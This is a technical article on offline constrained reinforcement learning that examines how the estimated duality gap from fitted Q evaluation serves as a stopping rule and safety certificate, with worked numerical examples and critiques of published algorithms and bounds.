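# The estimated duality gap from fitted Q evaluation as a stopping rule and safety certificate in offline constrained reinforcement learning

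## Learning a constrained policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act over many steps so that its total cost stays low. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state of the world. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed log of what earlier controllers did, without acting itself. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare, education, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where gathering fresh experience is expensive or dangerous.

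Many such tasks come with limits as well as a goal. A car, for example, should finish its route quickly while staying near the centre of its lane. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed the first algorithm for learning from a log under several such limits. The algorithm alternates between learning a policy and adjusting a set of penalty weights, and it stops when an estimate of the "duality gap" falls below a threshold. The threshold also appears in the paper's bounds on how badly the returned policy can do at its goal and how far it can exceed the limits, so a small estimated gap seems to be a safety certificate as well as a stopping rule. How much it certifies depends on the estimates used to compute it, which all come from the log.

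### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states. In state x, the policy π picks an action a, which incurs a cost c(x,a) and moves the world to a new state x′ with a probability that depends only on x and a. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs g₁, …, g_m, one for each quantity that has to stay under a limit.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less: a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Write C(π) for the expected discounted sum of c when π is in control, averaged over the possible starting states, and G(π) for the list of the same sums for the constraint costs. The problem is then:

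minimise C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ,

where τ holds one limit per constraint. In a test problem that Le and colleagues use, an agent crosses a frozen lake, with g = 1 for stepping into a hole and τ = 0.1. The episode ends at the hole, so G(π) is close to the probability of falling in. It is somewhat lower than that probability, because discounting makes a late fall count for less than an early one.

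The log D is a list of n transitions. Each contains a state, the action that the earlier controller took, the next state, the cost c and the constraint costs g. The earlier controller may have been poor or broken the limits. An engineer can compute a constraint cost and add it to the log after the data are collected, if it is a function of the recorded states and actions.

An offline learner cannot collect more data, so it can neither try an action missing from the log nor run its finished policy to see what happens. An ordinary reinforcement learner that overrates an action, by contrast, will sooner or later take it, see the bad result and correct itself. Prudencio and colleagues attribute the failure of many standard methods on static data to their designers' assumption that further interaction would repair mistakes. A policy that behaves differently from the earlier controller will also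 reach different states, and the log may have no data on some of them.

### From limits to penalties

The standard way to handle the limits is to turn them into penalties. The Lagrangian

L(π,λ) = C(π) + λ·(G(π) − τ)

adds to the objective each constraint's excess over its limit, multiplied by a non-negative weight. The weights λ are the dual variables. For a fixed λ the term λ·τ is a constant, so minimising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single cost c + λ·g. The log serves for every λ: the learner recomputes the cost column row by row and leaves the states and actions alone.

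Choosing λ by hand works badly. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five fixed weights on a simulated drone task, where the objective was a reward to maximise rather than a cost to minimise. At the two smallest weights, the constraint cost was more than 16 times the limit. At the two largest, it was zero, but the reward had fallen from about 0.9 to below 0.5. The algorithm therefore has to find λ itself, choosing the policy to minimise L and the weights to maximise it. If a policy breaks a limit, increasing the weight on that constraint raises L without bound, so the maximum over λ is finite only for policies within the limits. Minimising this maximum over π therefore gives back the original constrained problem.

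An algorithm that learns a policy for each λ in turn solves the problem in the opposite order, with the maximum over λ outside and the minimum over π inside. The two orders need not give the same value. Suppose there are only two policies and the limit is τ = 1. The cautious policy has C = 10 and G = 0, and the fast one has C = 2 and G = 4. Only the cautious policy meets the limit, so the constrained optimum is 10. For a given λ, the cautious policy has L = 10 − λ and the fast one has L = 2 + 3λ. The smaller of the two is largest at λ = 2, where both equal 8, so the opposite order gives 8.

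Allowing mixtures of policies removes the difference. A mixture policy draws one policy at random before the episode starts and follows it to the end, the definition that *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) also uses. Its expected cost is the weighted average of its members' costs, whatever kind of policies they are. In the example, a mixture that draws the fast policy with probability 0.25 has G = 0.25 × 4 = 1, exactly at the limit, and C = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Over mixtures, L is linear in the mixing probabilities as well as in λ, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped by von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games, a property called strong duality. Le and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, that some available policy keeps every constraint cost strictly below its limit.

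Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality differently. Because costs are not convex in the policy, they rewrite the problem in terms of the occupation measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends at each state and action. Every cost is linear in this measure, and the measures of all stochastic policies form a convex set. Their theorem needs the full set of stochastic policies, but the learner in Le and colleagues produces deterministic ones, so convexity has to come from mixing them.

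Because π is a mixture, G(π) ≤ τ limits the constraint cost only on average over episodes and does not guarantee that every policy in the mixture meets the limit. In the example, the mixture satisfies the constraint, but one episode in four runs a policy whose expected constraint cost is four times the limit.

The weights also need a cap because the update rule for λ works only on a bounded set. Le and colleagues cap the sum of the weights at a number B, noting that solving the original problem exactly would require B = ∞. A cap that is too low changes the solution. With B = 1 in the two-policy world, the fast policy has L = 2 + 3 = 5 against 9 for the cautious one, so the solution to the capped problem is to use the fast policy all the time, with a constraint cost four times the limit. Chemingui and colleagues saw the same effect on their drone task, where the constraint cost was 13.32 times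 the limit with a cap of 2, 0.23 times with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10, though the reward dropped with each increase in the cap. Bounding the weights remains standard. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the best weight in its setting lies in a bounded interval and searches only there.

### The loop

Le and colleagues' algorithm uses two subroutines. Fitted Q iteration (FQI) learns a policy for a given cost, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates the expected discounted cost of a given policy. The weights start equal, and each round t runs as follows.

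1. FQI learns a policy π_t for the cost c + λ_t·g.
2. FQE estimates C(π_t) and G(π_t).
3. The algorithm adds π_t to the mixture π̂, which gives equal probability to every policy so far, and averages the weights so far into λ̂. The estimated costs of π̂ are the averages of the FQE estimates for its members, so the mixture needs no evaluation of its own.
4. From these averages the algorithm computes the estimated gap. If the gap is at most ω, it returns π̂.
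5. Otherwise it multiplies each weight by exp(η × excess), where the excess is the FQE estimate of that constraint's cost minus its limit and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to B.

A violated constraint thus gains weight, and the next policy is penalised more for violating it. The rescaling also includes a dummy weight with zero excess. When every real constraint has slack, weight shifts to the dummy, so the real weights can sum to less than B. In the published pseudo-code, the exponent in step 5 has a minus sign, which would take weight away from violated constraints. This must be an error, since the weights have to maximise L. The scheme comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which trains classifiers under fairness limits and adds the excess in its update.

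The two-policy world shows why the loop keeps averages. When λ is below 2, the best policy is the fast one, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 2, the best policy is the cautious one, and λ falls again. No single round produces the right answer, but over many rounds the share of fast policies approaches a quarter. Storing every policy takes memory, so Chemingui and colleagues return only the last one in their experiments. In the two-policy world, doing so would either incur a needless cost of 10 or violate the limit. By contrast, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), which interacts with its environment as it learns, outputs a mixture of all its intermediate policies.

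### Fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation

Both subroutines learn a Q-function, where Q(x,a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state x and following some policy from then on. FQI is the older of the two. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for rewards, with a maximum where a cost version has a minimum. It starts from an arbitrary function Q₀, for instance zero everywhere. In round k it goes through the log and computes for each transition the target

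y = c + γ min_a Q_{k−1}(x′,a),

where c stands for whatever cost FQI has to minimise, here c + λ·g. It then fits a new function Q_k by least-squares regression, with the logged state and action as input and y as output. After K rounds the policy picks, in each state, the action with the lowest Q_K.

FQE, which Le and colleagues introduced for this algorithm, changes one term. In place of the cheapest next action it uses the action that the policy under evaluation would take:

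y = c + γ Q_{k−1}(x′,π(x′)).

Its estimate for a starting state x is Q_K(x,π(x)). To evaluate a constraint, FQE runs with g in place of c.

Starting from zero, the first round of either method learns only the cost of the next step, and each later round adds one more step. With exact regression, the discounted costs beyond K steps total at most γᴷ/(1 − γ) times the largest single cost, or about 0.05 times for γ = 0.9 and K = 50. Each logged transition shows only one of the possible next states, so its regression target is noisy, and least squares fits the average of such targets.

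An example with three states and a log of five transitions is small enough to work by hand. Each step has a constraint cost g, the discount factor is 0.9, and state 3 is terminal. The policy being evaluated goes slow in state 1, fast in state 2 and slow in state 3. The regression starts from Q₀ = 0 and stores a separate number for every state and action, so fitting it means averaging the targets that share a state and action.

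| State | Action | g | Next state | Target, update 1 | Target, update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
| 1 | slow | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| 2 | fast | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 |
| 2 | slow | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |
| 3 | slow | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

The first update sets Q₁(1,slow) = 1, Q₁(2,fast) = 4, Q₁(2,slow) = 2 and Q₁(3,slow) = 0. In the second update, the target for the first transition becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, because the transition leads to state 2, where the policy chooses fast. The other transition from state 1 has a target of 1, so Q₂(1,slow) is the average, 2.8. Further updates change nothing. If episodes start in state 1 and the limit is 2.5, the estimated excess is 0.3 and λ increases.

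If we had used FQI's minimum over actions instead of the policy's own action, the first target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the average 1.9. That average is under the limit, but it is the cost of a policy that goes slow in state 2. The log also has no transition for going fast in state 1, so that entry stays at its initial value of zero. FQE would therefore estimate a constraint cost of zero for any policy that starts by going fast in state 1, however dangerous the move is.

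### Why checking a constraint takes an estimate

The supervised problem that Agarwal and colleagues studied does not require any of this machinery. For example, a bank might want a classifier that approves loans at the same rate in two groups. It can run the classifier on every applicant in its data and count the approvals in each group. The applicants are the same whichever classifier the bank tries, so the count is exact for the sample. The only remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the groups get larger, typically in inverse proportion to the square root of their size. Agarwal and colleagues held out a quarter of each data set as a test set, which provides an independent check.

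A policy affects the data it encounters, so averaging the logged constraint costs measures how the earlier controller performed, not how a new policy would. Holding out part of the log does not help, because the same controller produced that part too. To find G(π), the learner has to estimate what would have happened if the new policy π had made the decisions, a task known as off-policy evaluation. One approach reweights the logged episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. It is unbiased but often has high variance. Regression-based approaches, such as FQE, have lower variance but can be biased. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches.

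Chemingui and colleagues count four calls to off-policy evaluation and two to a policy learner in every round of the 2019 algorithm. Two of the evaluations and one of the learning calls serve only to compute the estimated gap. Because they consider off-policy evaluation unstable and computationally demanding, their practical method avoids it. The method picks λ from a short list of fixed values with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option does best. With no estimated gap to use as a stopping rule, it trains for a fixed 100,000 iterations. To check whether the resulting policies kept to the limit, they ran each one in the simulator for twenty episodes, a test that is unavailable to a learner with only logged data.

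## What the duality gap is and how it is estimated

After t rounds the algorithm holds an average pair, made up of the mixture π̂ and the average weights λ̂. The duality gap measures how far this pair is from a point where no change to either half would improve it. To compute the gap, hold π̂ fixed and find the weights that make L as large as possible, then hold λ̂ fixed and find the policy that makes L as small as possible. The true gap is the difference between the two results:

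Γ = max_λ L(π̂,λ) − min_π L(π,λ̂).

The upper value is the maximum over all non-negative weights that sum to at most B, and the lower value is the minimum over all policies and their mixtures. Both use the exact costs C and G.

The gap is never negative. The upper value is at least L(π̂,λ̂), because λ̂ is one of the weights over which the maximum runs. The lower value is at most L(π̂,λ̂), because π̂ is one of the policies over which the minimum runs. Subtracting L(π̂,λ̂) and adding it back splits the gap into two parts:

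Γ = [max_λ L(π̂,λ) − L(π̂,λ̂)] + [L(π̂,λ̂) − min_π L(π,λ̂)].

Neither bracket can be negative, so Γ is zero only when both are zero. Both are zero exactly when no change of weights raises L and no change of policy lowers it, which is the definition of a saddle point.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one constraint with τ = 0.10, the cap is B = 10, and the learner can choose between two policies. Fast has C = 0.20 and G = 0.30, and safe has C = 0.60 and G = 0.05. Their Lagrangians are

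L(fast,λ) = 0.20 + 0.20λ and L(safe,λ) = 0.60 − 0.05λ.

The two lines cross at λ* = 1.6, where both equal 0.52. A mixture with 20% fast has G = 0.10, exactly at the limit, and C = 0.52. This mixture and λ* form a saddle point. L stays at 0.52 if only the weight changes, because the excess is zero, or if only the policy changes, because both policies have the same L at λ*.

Now suppose the loop has reached 25% fast and λ̂ = 1.5. The mixture has C = 0.50 and G = 0.1125, which is 0.0125 over the limit. L is largest at λ = 10, so the upper value is 0.50 + 10 × 0.0125 = 0.625. At λ̂ = 1.5, fast has L = 0.500 and safe has L = 0.525, so the lower value is 0.500 and the gap is 0.125.

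| Share of fast | λ̂ | C(π̂) | G(π̂) | Upper value | Lower value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.1000 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.1125 | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.105 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.1125 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.0875 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.040 |

Five percentage points too much of the fast policy increases the gap far more than five points too little, because the upper value multiplies any excess over the constraint limit by B and adds nothing for slack.

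The gap can also be zero when the cap B is too low. With B = 1, the all-fast policy paired with λ = 1 has upper and lower values of 0.40, so the gap is zero even though the policy's constraint cost is three times the limit. A zero gap identifies the right mixture only if the cap exceeds λ* = 1.6.

A mixture that is a solution with some positive λ* need not be a solution with λ = 1, although Chemingui and colleagues argue that it is, and that bounding the weight therefore does no harm. In the example, at λ = 1, fast has L = 0.40 while the 20% mixture still has L = 0.52, so the mixture is no longer the minimiser and the gap is 0.12. They rely on the product of weight and excess being zero, which is true for any weight when the excess is zero, but they do not check whether the policy is still the minimiser. Their drone results, which changed sharply with the cap, are consistent with the example.

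### The upper value

The algorithm does not have access to C and G, so it uses FQE estimates Ĉ and Ĝ. The estimated gap Γ̂ is the estimated upper value minus the estimated lower value.

The upper value needs no search. With π̂ fixed, Ĉ(π̂) is a constant, and each unit of weight on constraint i adds that constraint's estimated excess, Ĝ_i(π̂) − τ_i. L is therefore largest when all B units are on the constraint with the largest excess, or when every weight is zero if no excess is positive:

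L̂_max = Ĉ(π̂) + B · max(0, max_i [Ĝ_i(π̂) − τ_i]).

For example, if B = 10 and two constraints are exceeded by 0.02 and 0.05, the penalty is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Splitting the weight evenly would give only 0.35. The smaller excess does not affect the penalty, which would still be 0.5 if that excess rose to 0.04.

A large B makes the gap very sensitive to small violations. Le and colleagues used B = 30 on the frozen lake, so an estimated violation of 0.01 adds 0.3 to the upper value, while the objective differs by at most 1 between the best and worst policies.

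The dummy weight takes up whatever part of B the real weights leave, so every real weight can be set to zero. With one constraint and B = 10, the real weight and the dummy weight both start at 5.

Without the dummy, the single weight in the fast/safe example would always be 10. At λ = 10, fast has L = 2.20 and safe has L = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the learner would choose safe in every round. The upper and lower values would both be 0.10, so the gap would be zero even though safe has a cost of 0.60 and the best mixture has a cost of 0.52.

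Only this update rule needs a dummy. In an appendix, Le and colleagues describe a variant that updates the weights by gradient steps and caps the Euclidean length of λ, rather than its sum, at B. For non-negative weights, the penalty in the upper value is then B times the square root of the sum of the squared positive excesses. With B = 10 and excesses of 0.03 and 0.04, the penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.4 under the cap on the sum, so the same policy can have a different gap under each cap.

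### The lower value

The lower value has no such formula, because minimising L over policies is a full reinforcement learning problem. The policies in the mixture do not solve it, because FQI learned each one for the weights of a single round, and the average λ̂ may differ from all of those weights.

The algorithm therefore runs FQI once more, with the cost c + λ̂·g, to get a new policy π̃. It then runs FQE on π̃ for the objective and for each constraint, and computes

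L̂_min = Ĉ(π̃) + λ̂·(Ĝ(π̃) − τ).

In the example with λ̂ = 1.5, the fast policy has a combined cost of 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.65 and the safe policy has 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.675, so an accurate FQI run returns the fast policy. Subtracting the constant λ̂τ = 0.15 gives the lower value, 0.50. If FQI returned the safe policy by mistake, the lower value would be too high and the gap too small.

The algorithm does not add the new policy to the mixture. FQI's last Q-function already contains an estimate of the combined cost of π̃, but the algorithm does not use it, so both halves of the gap rely on the same evaluation method.

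### Why the mixture's costs are plain averages

The upper value requires the costs of the whole mixture, which FQE as written cannot estimate directly. Its regression target needs one definite action for each next state, and in a mixture that action also depends on which member the draw selected. The algorithm instead evaluates each member in the round that produced it and takes the average:

Ĉ(π̂) = (1/t) · [Ĉ(π₁) + … + Ĉ(π_t)],

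and likewise for Ĝ. With exact values this average is the mixture's true cost, because the draw happens only once per episode.

Averaging would fail if the agent drew a new policy at every step. For example, suppose every move on a grid succeeds and there is a hole one square east and one square south of the start. A policy that always goes east and one that always goes south both miss the hole, so the average of their constraint costs is zero. But an agent that chooses between them with equal probability at each step has a 0.5 probability of falling in after two moves.

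Averaging the parameters of policies does not work either. As printed, the gradient variant in the appendix to Le and colleagues' paper averages the coefficients of linear Q-functions and returns the single policy that acts greedily on the result. But it computes the gap from the average of the individual policies' estimated costs, which can be quite different from the cost of the returned policy. The main algorithm avoids this mismatch because it returns a true mixture of the policies.

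### The stopping rule in fair classification

The rule comes, with one change, from Agarwal and colleagues, who treat fair classification as a game. One player chooses a classifier to minimize L, and the other chooses the weights to maximize it. They credit the scheme to Freund and Schapire's 1996 work on zero-sum games. They stop at what they call a ν-approximate saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than ν by switching.

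The two brackets in the formula for Γ are the two possible gains. Agarwal and colleagues stop when the larger gain is at most ν, whereas Le and colleagues stop when the sum of the gains is at most ω. In the example with 25% fast and λ̂ = 1.5, L(π̂,λ̂) is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.0125 = 0.51875. The weight player can gain 0.625 − 0.51875 = 0.10625, and the policy player can gain 0.51875 − 0.500 = 0.01875, for a sum of 0.125. With a threshold of 0.11, Agarwal and colleagues would stop here, and Le and colleagues would continue. The difference between the rules is limited because the sum is never more than twice the larger gain.

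Later work uses the term "duality gap" loosely. Fairlearn, a Python library that implements the 2018 algorithm, describes ν as the "Convergence threshold for the duality gap", although ν in that algorithm limits the larger gain, not the sum. By default, the library re-optimises the mixing probabilities after each round, over all the classifiers found so far. In the fast/safe example, this step could find the 20% mixture as soon as both policies had appeared, whereas equal probabilities can give exactly 20% only when the number of rounds is a multiple of five.

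*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to classifiers with more than two classes and gives a one-sided formula for the gap. The formula subtracts the L of the current mixture from the largest L of any single classifier. Because the classifier player minimizes L, the maximum should probably be a minimum and the subtraction reversed. Even with that correction, the formula measures only how much the classifier player could gain. In the fast/safe example, the corresponding gain for the policy player is zero for all fast at λ = 0, even though the constraint cost there is three times the limit. The paper's convergence theorem bounds the two-sided gap, so its printed stopping rule is weaker than the theorem.

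### Quantities that resemble the gap

In optimisation theory, "duality gap" often means the difference between the constrained optimum and the dual optimum, which is the value with the order of minimum and maximum swapped. This difference depends only on the problem, so running an algorithm for longer does not change it. If the example did not allow mixtures, the constrained optimum would be 0.60, from the safe policy, and the dual optimum would be 0.52. Strong duality would fail by 0.08, so Γ could never drop below 0.08, and a loop with a smaller threshold would never stop. Paternain and colleagues' theorem that the duality gap is zero is about this difference between optima. Γ is computed for a particular pair (π̂,λ̂) and can be large even when strong duality holds.

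Regret compares the weights that the algorithm used with the best fixed weights in hindsight. Averaged over T rounds, it is

max_λ (1/T) Σ L(π_t,λ) − (1/T) Σ L(π_t,λ_t).

The first term equals the upper value, because L(π̂,λ) is the average of L(π_t,λ) over the rounds. If every π_t is an exact best response to λ_t, the second term cannot exceed the lower value, because no single policy can do better against the average weights than the π_t did on average. The average regret is then at least the gap, and Le and colleagues use this to prove that their algorithm stops.

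The average regret and the gap still differ. The pair with 25% fast and λ̂ = 1.5 could come from one round at λ = 0.9, where fast is best, and three rounds at λ = 1.7, where safe is best. The average of L(π_t,λ_t) is then 0.48125, so the average regret is 0.14375, compared with a gap of 0.125. Regret can also be smaller than the gap if the policies are not best responses. A faulty learner that returned safe in every round, with λ always at zero, would have zero regret and a gap of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

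Bellman error measures the accuracy of a Q-function. It is the difference between Q(x,a) and the value that one exact update would give, which is the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. The costs in the fast/safe example are exact, so the Q-functions behind them would have no Bellman error. The gap at 25% fast is still 0.125, and only a different mixture or different average weights can reduce it, so a larger log or a better regression method would not help.

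A training curve can flatten while the gap is still large, because the costs of π̂ are averages over all rounds and move less as rounds accumulate. In the example, the thousandth policy can change C(π̂) by at most 0.4/1000 = 0.0004, whatever the gap is. The costs of the individual policies can also keep jumping between 0.20 and 0.60 while the gap of the average pair shrinks.

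## Using the estimated gap to decide when to stop

A stopping rule is useful only if the loop eventually meets it. Le and colleagues prove that the loop meets any threshold ω above zero when the costs and best responses are exact. When they are estimated, the loop can stop too early or never stop.

### Why the exact loop halts

The proof needs the weight updates to come from a no-regret method, one whose average regret goes to zero as rounds accumulate, whatever policies it faces. Write R_T for the average regret after T rounds, so that the upper value is (1/T) Σ L(π_t,λ_t) + R_T. Each π_t is a best response to λ_t, so using some other policy π in every round cannot make the sum smaller:

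(1/T) Σ L(π_t,λ_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ L(π,λ_t) = L(π,λ̂).

The equality holds because L is linear in λ. The upper value is therefore at most L(π,λ̂) + R_T for every π, including the one that minimises L(π,λ̂). Hence Γ ≤ R_T, so the loop stops by the time R_T falls to ω. The average regret of common no-regret methods shrinks like 1/√T, so the number of rounds grows at most like 1/ω².

### How many rounds it takes

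For the exponentiated update in the main algorithm, the standard bound on average regret is B log(m+1)/(ηT) + ηBḠ², where m is the number of constraints, η is the step size and Ḡ bounds the size of any excess. The first term comes from starting with equal weights and fades with time. The second comes from overshooting and stays. Theorem 4.1 of Le and colleagues bounds the estimated gap by twice this amount:

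Γ̂ ≤ 2B log(m+1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ².

With η = ω/(4Ḡ²B), the second term equals ω/2, and the first falls to ω/2 after

T = 16B²Ḡ² log(m+1)/ω²

rounds. Halving ω or doubling B quadruples the count, while going from one constraint to ten multiplies it by only about 3.5.

The factor of two is unnecessary. The theorem's proof introduces it by bounding the two brackets of the gap separately, each by the average regret, and adding the results. The argument above bounds their sum by a single average regret. With η = ω/(2Ḡ²B), this bound gives 4B²Ḡ² log(m+1)/ω² rounds, a quarter as many. Agarwal and colleagues state this smaller count for the larger of the two gains, and the same argument extends it to their sum.

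Le and colleagues introduce Ḡ as a bound on the constraint cost of a single step, but the excess in the update is a discounted sum over the whole episode. With γ = 0.9, that sum can be ten times the single-step bound, which would make the count 100 times larger.

These counts are worst-case bounds. On the frozen lake, with B = 30, one constraint and a constraint cost of at most 1, the theorem's bound is about a million rounds for ω = 0.1. In the fast/safe example, where B = 10 and the largest excess is 0.20, the bound is 4,436 rounds for the same ω, with η = 0.0625. Working through the loop shows that the gap actually reaches 0.1 after about 830 rounds. The weight starts at 5, and the learner picks safe for about 530 rounds while the weight falls to 1.6. After that, the learner picks fast in about one round in five, and the gap after T rounds in total is roughly 83/T.

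A step size of 1 would bring the gap below 0.1 in about 55 rounds, although the theorem's bound at that step size never drops below 0.8. The step size Le and colleagues used on the frozen lake, η = 50, is also far too large for the bound to be informative. Fairlearn's fair-classification loop, in *exponentiated_gradient.py*, starts with a large step and reduces it when the best gap so far has not shrunk enough since the last check.

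### The sign of the weight update

All of this assumes that the weights move in the right direction. Both the preprint and the conference version of Le and colleagues' paper misprint the update with a minus sign, multiplying each weight by exp(−ηz), where z is the estimated excess. Textbooks often state the method this way for a player who wants z to be small, but the player setting the weights here is maximising and needs a plus sign, as in Fairlearn's code.

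With the sign as printed, the fast/safe loop never reaches the right mixture. The weight starts at 5 and the learner picks safe, which has slack. The update then raises the weight, so the learner picks safe again. The weight climbs towards 10 and the gap approaches 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. With a cap of B = 3, the weight starts at 1.5 and the learner picks fast, which exceeds the constraint limit by a factor of three. This violation lowers the weight, so the learner keeps picking fast, and the gap approaches 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

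In both cases the gap stays large, so a small threshold would keep the loop from returning the wrong policy. Le and colleagues report a gap that falls quickly towards zero on the frozen lake, which suggests their code used the correct sign.

The gradient variant in their appendix has a different flaw as printed. Its projection step shortens λ when it is too long but does not set negative weights to zero. A constraint with slack could therefore get a negative weight, which would reward the learner for incurring that cost.

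### Stopping too early

Theorem 4.1 concerns the estimated gap, and its proof replaces L with L̂, the Lagrangian built from FQE estimates. Most steps still hold, since L̂ is also linear in λ and the update uses the estimated excesses. The best-response step does not hold, because it now requires each π_t to minimise L̂ over all policies, but FQI uses its own Q-function rather than the FQE estimates.

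A perfect fit would be hard to guarantee with neural networks, which Le and colleagues use for both subroutines in their car-racing experiment. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), which studies constrained classifiers, points out that a deep network can make both the objective and the constraints non-convex in its parameters. Training may then end at a solution that is not the best response.

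The lower value has a related problem because the proof uses min_π L̂(π,λ̂), while the algorithm computes L̂(π̃,λ̂) for the policy π̃ that FQI returns, which is always at least the minimum. A poor π̃ therefore raises the lower value and shrinks the gap, and the loop may stop for that reason alone.

In the fast/safe example at 25% fast and λ̂ = 1.5, the upper value is 0.625 and the true gap is 0.125. Even if every FQE estimate is exact, FQI might return a suboptimal policy with C = 0.70 and G = 0.05. Its Lagrangian is 0.70 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.625, so the estimated gap is zero. The loop then stops whatever the threshold and returns a mixture that exceeds the limit by 0.0125.

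| Policy returned by FQI | C | G | Lower value | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.100 |
| Clumsy | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Clumsier | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.675 | −0.050 |

Game theorists face the same difficulty with exploitability, the total amount that the players of a two-player zero-sum game could gain by switching to their best responses. In a large game such as poker, computing an exact best response often takes too much computation, so researchers train an opponent to exploit the strategy and measure how much it wins. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. For the duality gap, the best weights come from a formula and only the policy's best response is approximate, so the estimated gap is also a lower bound, apart from evaluation error. With the same caveat, a large estimate proves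 that the pair is far from a saddle point, but a small one may only mean that FQI found a poor response.

Checking in every round makes this worse, because one bad response is enough to end the loop. If FQI had an independent 1% chance in each round of failing badly enough to pass the test, the chance of a false stop would be 63% within 100 rounds and over 99.9% within 830.

### Comparing with the stored policies

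The estimated gap can be repaired with policies the algorithm already has. FQE has evaluated every member of the mixture, so computing each one's estimated Lagrangian at λ̂ takes only a few multiplications. The lower value should be the smallest of these estimates and L̂(π̃,λ̂). In the example, the mixture contains the policy fast, whose Lagrangian at λ̂ = 1.5 is 0.500. The repaired gap is therefore 0.125 in all four rows of the table, and the loop continues. The comparison can also include the policies that FQI returned in earlier checks, since FQE has already evaluated them. Fairlearn's bookkeeping similarly allows for a best response that is a classifier it has already stored.

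The repaired gap cannot be negative. L̂(π̂,λ̂) is the average of the stored policies' Lagrangians, so at least one of those Lagrangians is at or below this average, and the upper value is at or above it.

Without the repair, a negative gap proves that the response is poor, because some stored policy has a lower estimated Lagrangian than the one FQI has just returned. The published test checks only whether the gap is at most ω, so the algorithm stops when the gap is negative. A better implementation would treat a negative gap as an error. L̂(π̃,λ̂) > L̂(π̂,λ̂) also proves that the response is poor, even when the gap is still positive. Both proofs rely on the FQE estimates, so the fault may lie with FQE instead of FQI.

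The repair is only partial because it cannot supply a policy that FQI has never found. Suppose FQI returned the fast policy in every round, however high the weight. The weight would rise to 10, where the fast policy's upper and lower values are both 2.20. The repaired gap would approach zero even though the constraint cost is three times the limit. If the safe policy were included, the lower value would be 0.10 and the gap 2.10. Comparing Ĝ(π̂) directly with τ would reveal this failure. If FQI instead returned the safe policy in every round, the weight and the repaired gap would both fall to zero and no constraint estimate would look wrong, even though the mixture's task cost would be 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the best mixture.

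An engineer can add other policies to the comparison, for example from FQI runs with a different regression method. Each new policy requires one FQE run for the objective and one for each constraint. Adding a policy can only reduce the lower value or leave it unchanged, so the algorithm may stop later but never earlier.

### When the gap never reaches the threshold

Errors can also keep the estimated gap above ω forever. Let ε_E be the largest FQE error over the policies and costs evaluated, and ε_I the largest amount by which any π_t falls short of the true best response to λ_t. Since the weights sum to at most B, an error of ε_E in every cost changes the Lagrangian by at most (1+B)ε_E.

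The upper value equals the average of L̂(π_t,λ_t) plus the average regret, now computed from the estimates. For each round,

L̂(π_t,λ_t) ≤ L(π_t,λ_t) + (1+B)ε_E
≤ L(π̃,λ_t) + ε_I + (1+B)ε_E.

Averaging over the rounds turns L(π̃,λ_t) into L(π̃,λ̂), and replacing this exact value by its estimate costs another (1+B)ε_E. The result is

Γ̂ ≤ average regret + ε_I + 2(1+B)ε_E.

Only the first term is guaranteed to shrink with more rounds. The other two depend on how good FQI and FQE are, and the gap is not guaranteed to fall below their sum. An evaluation error of 0.01 adds 0.22 to this sum when B = 10 and 0.62 with the frozen-lake cap of B = 30. Theorem 4.1 has no such terms because its proof assumes that each π_t minimises L̂. The actual algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to stop within the number of rounds the theorem gives. The shortfall of π̃ does not appear in the bound because a poor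 π̃ only makes the estimated gap smaller.

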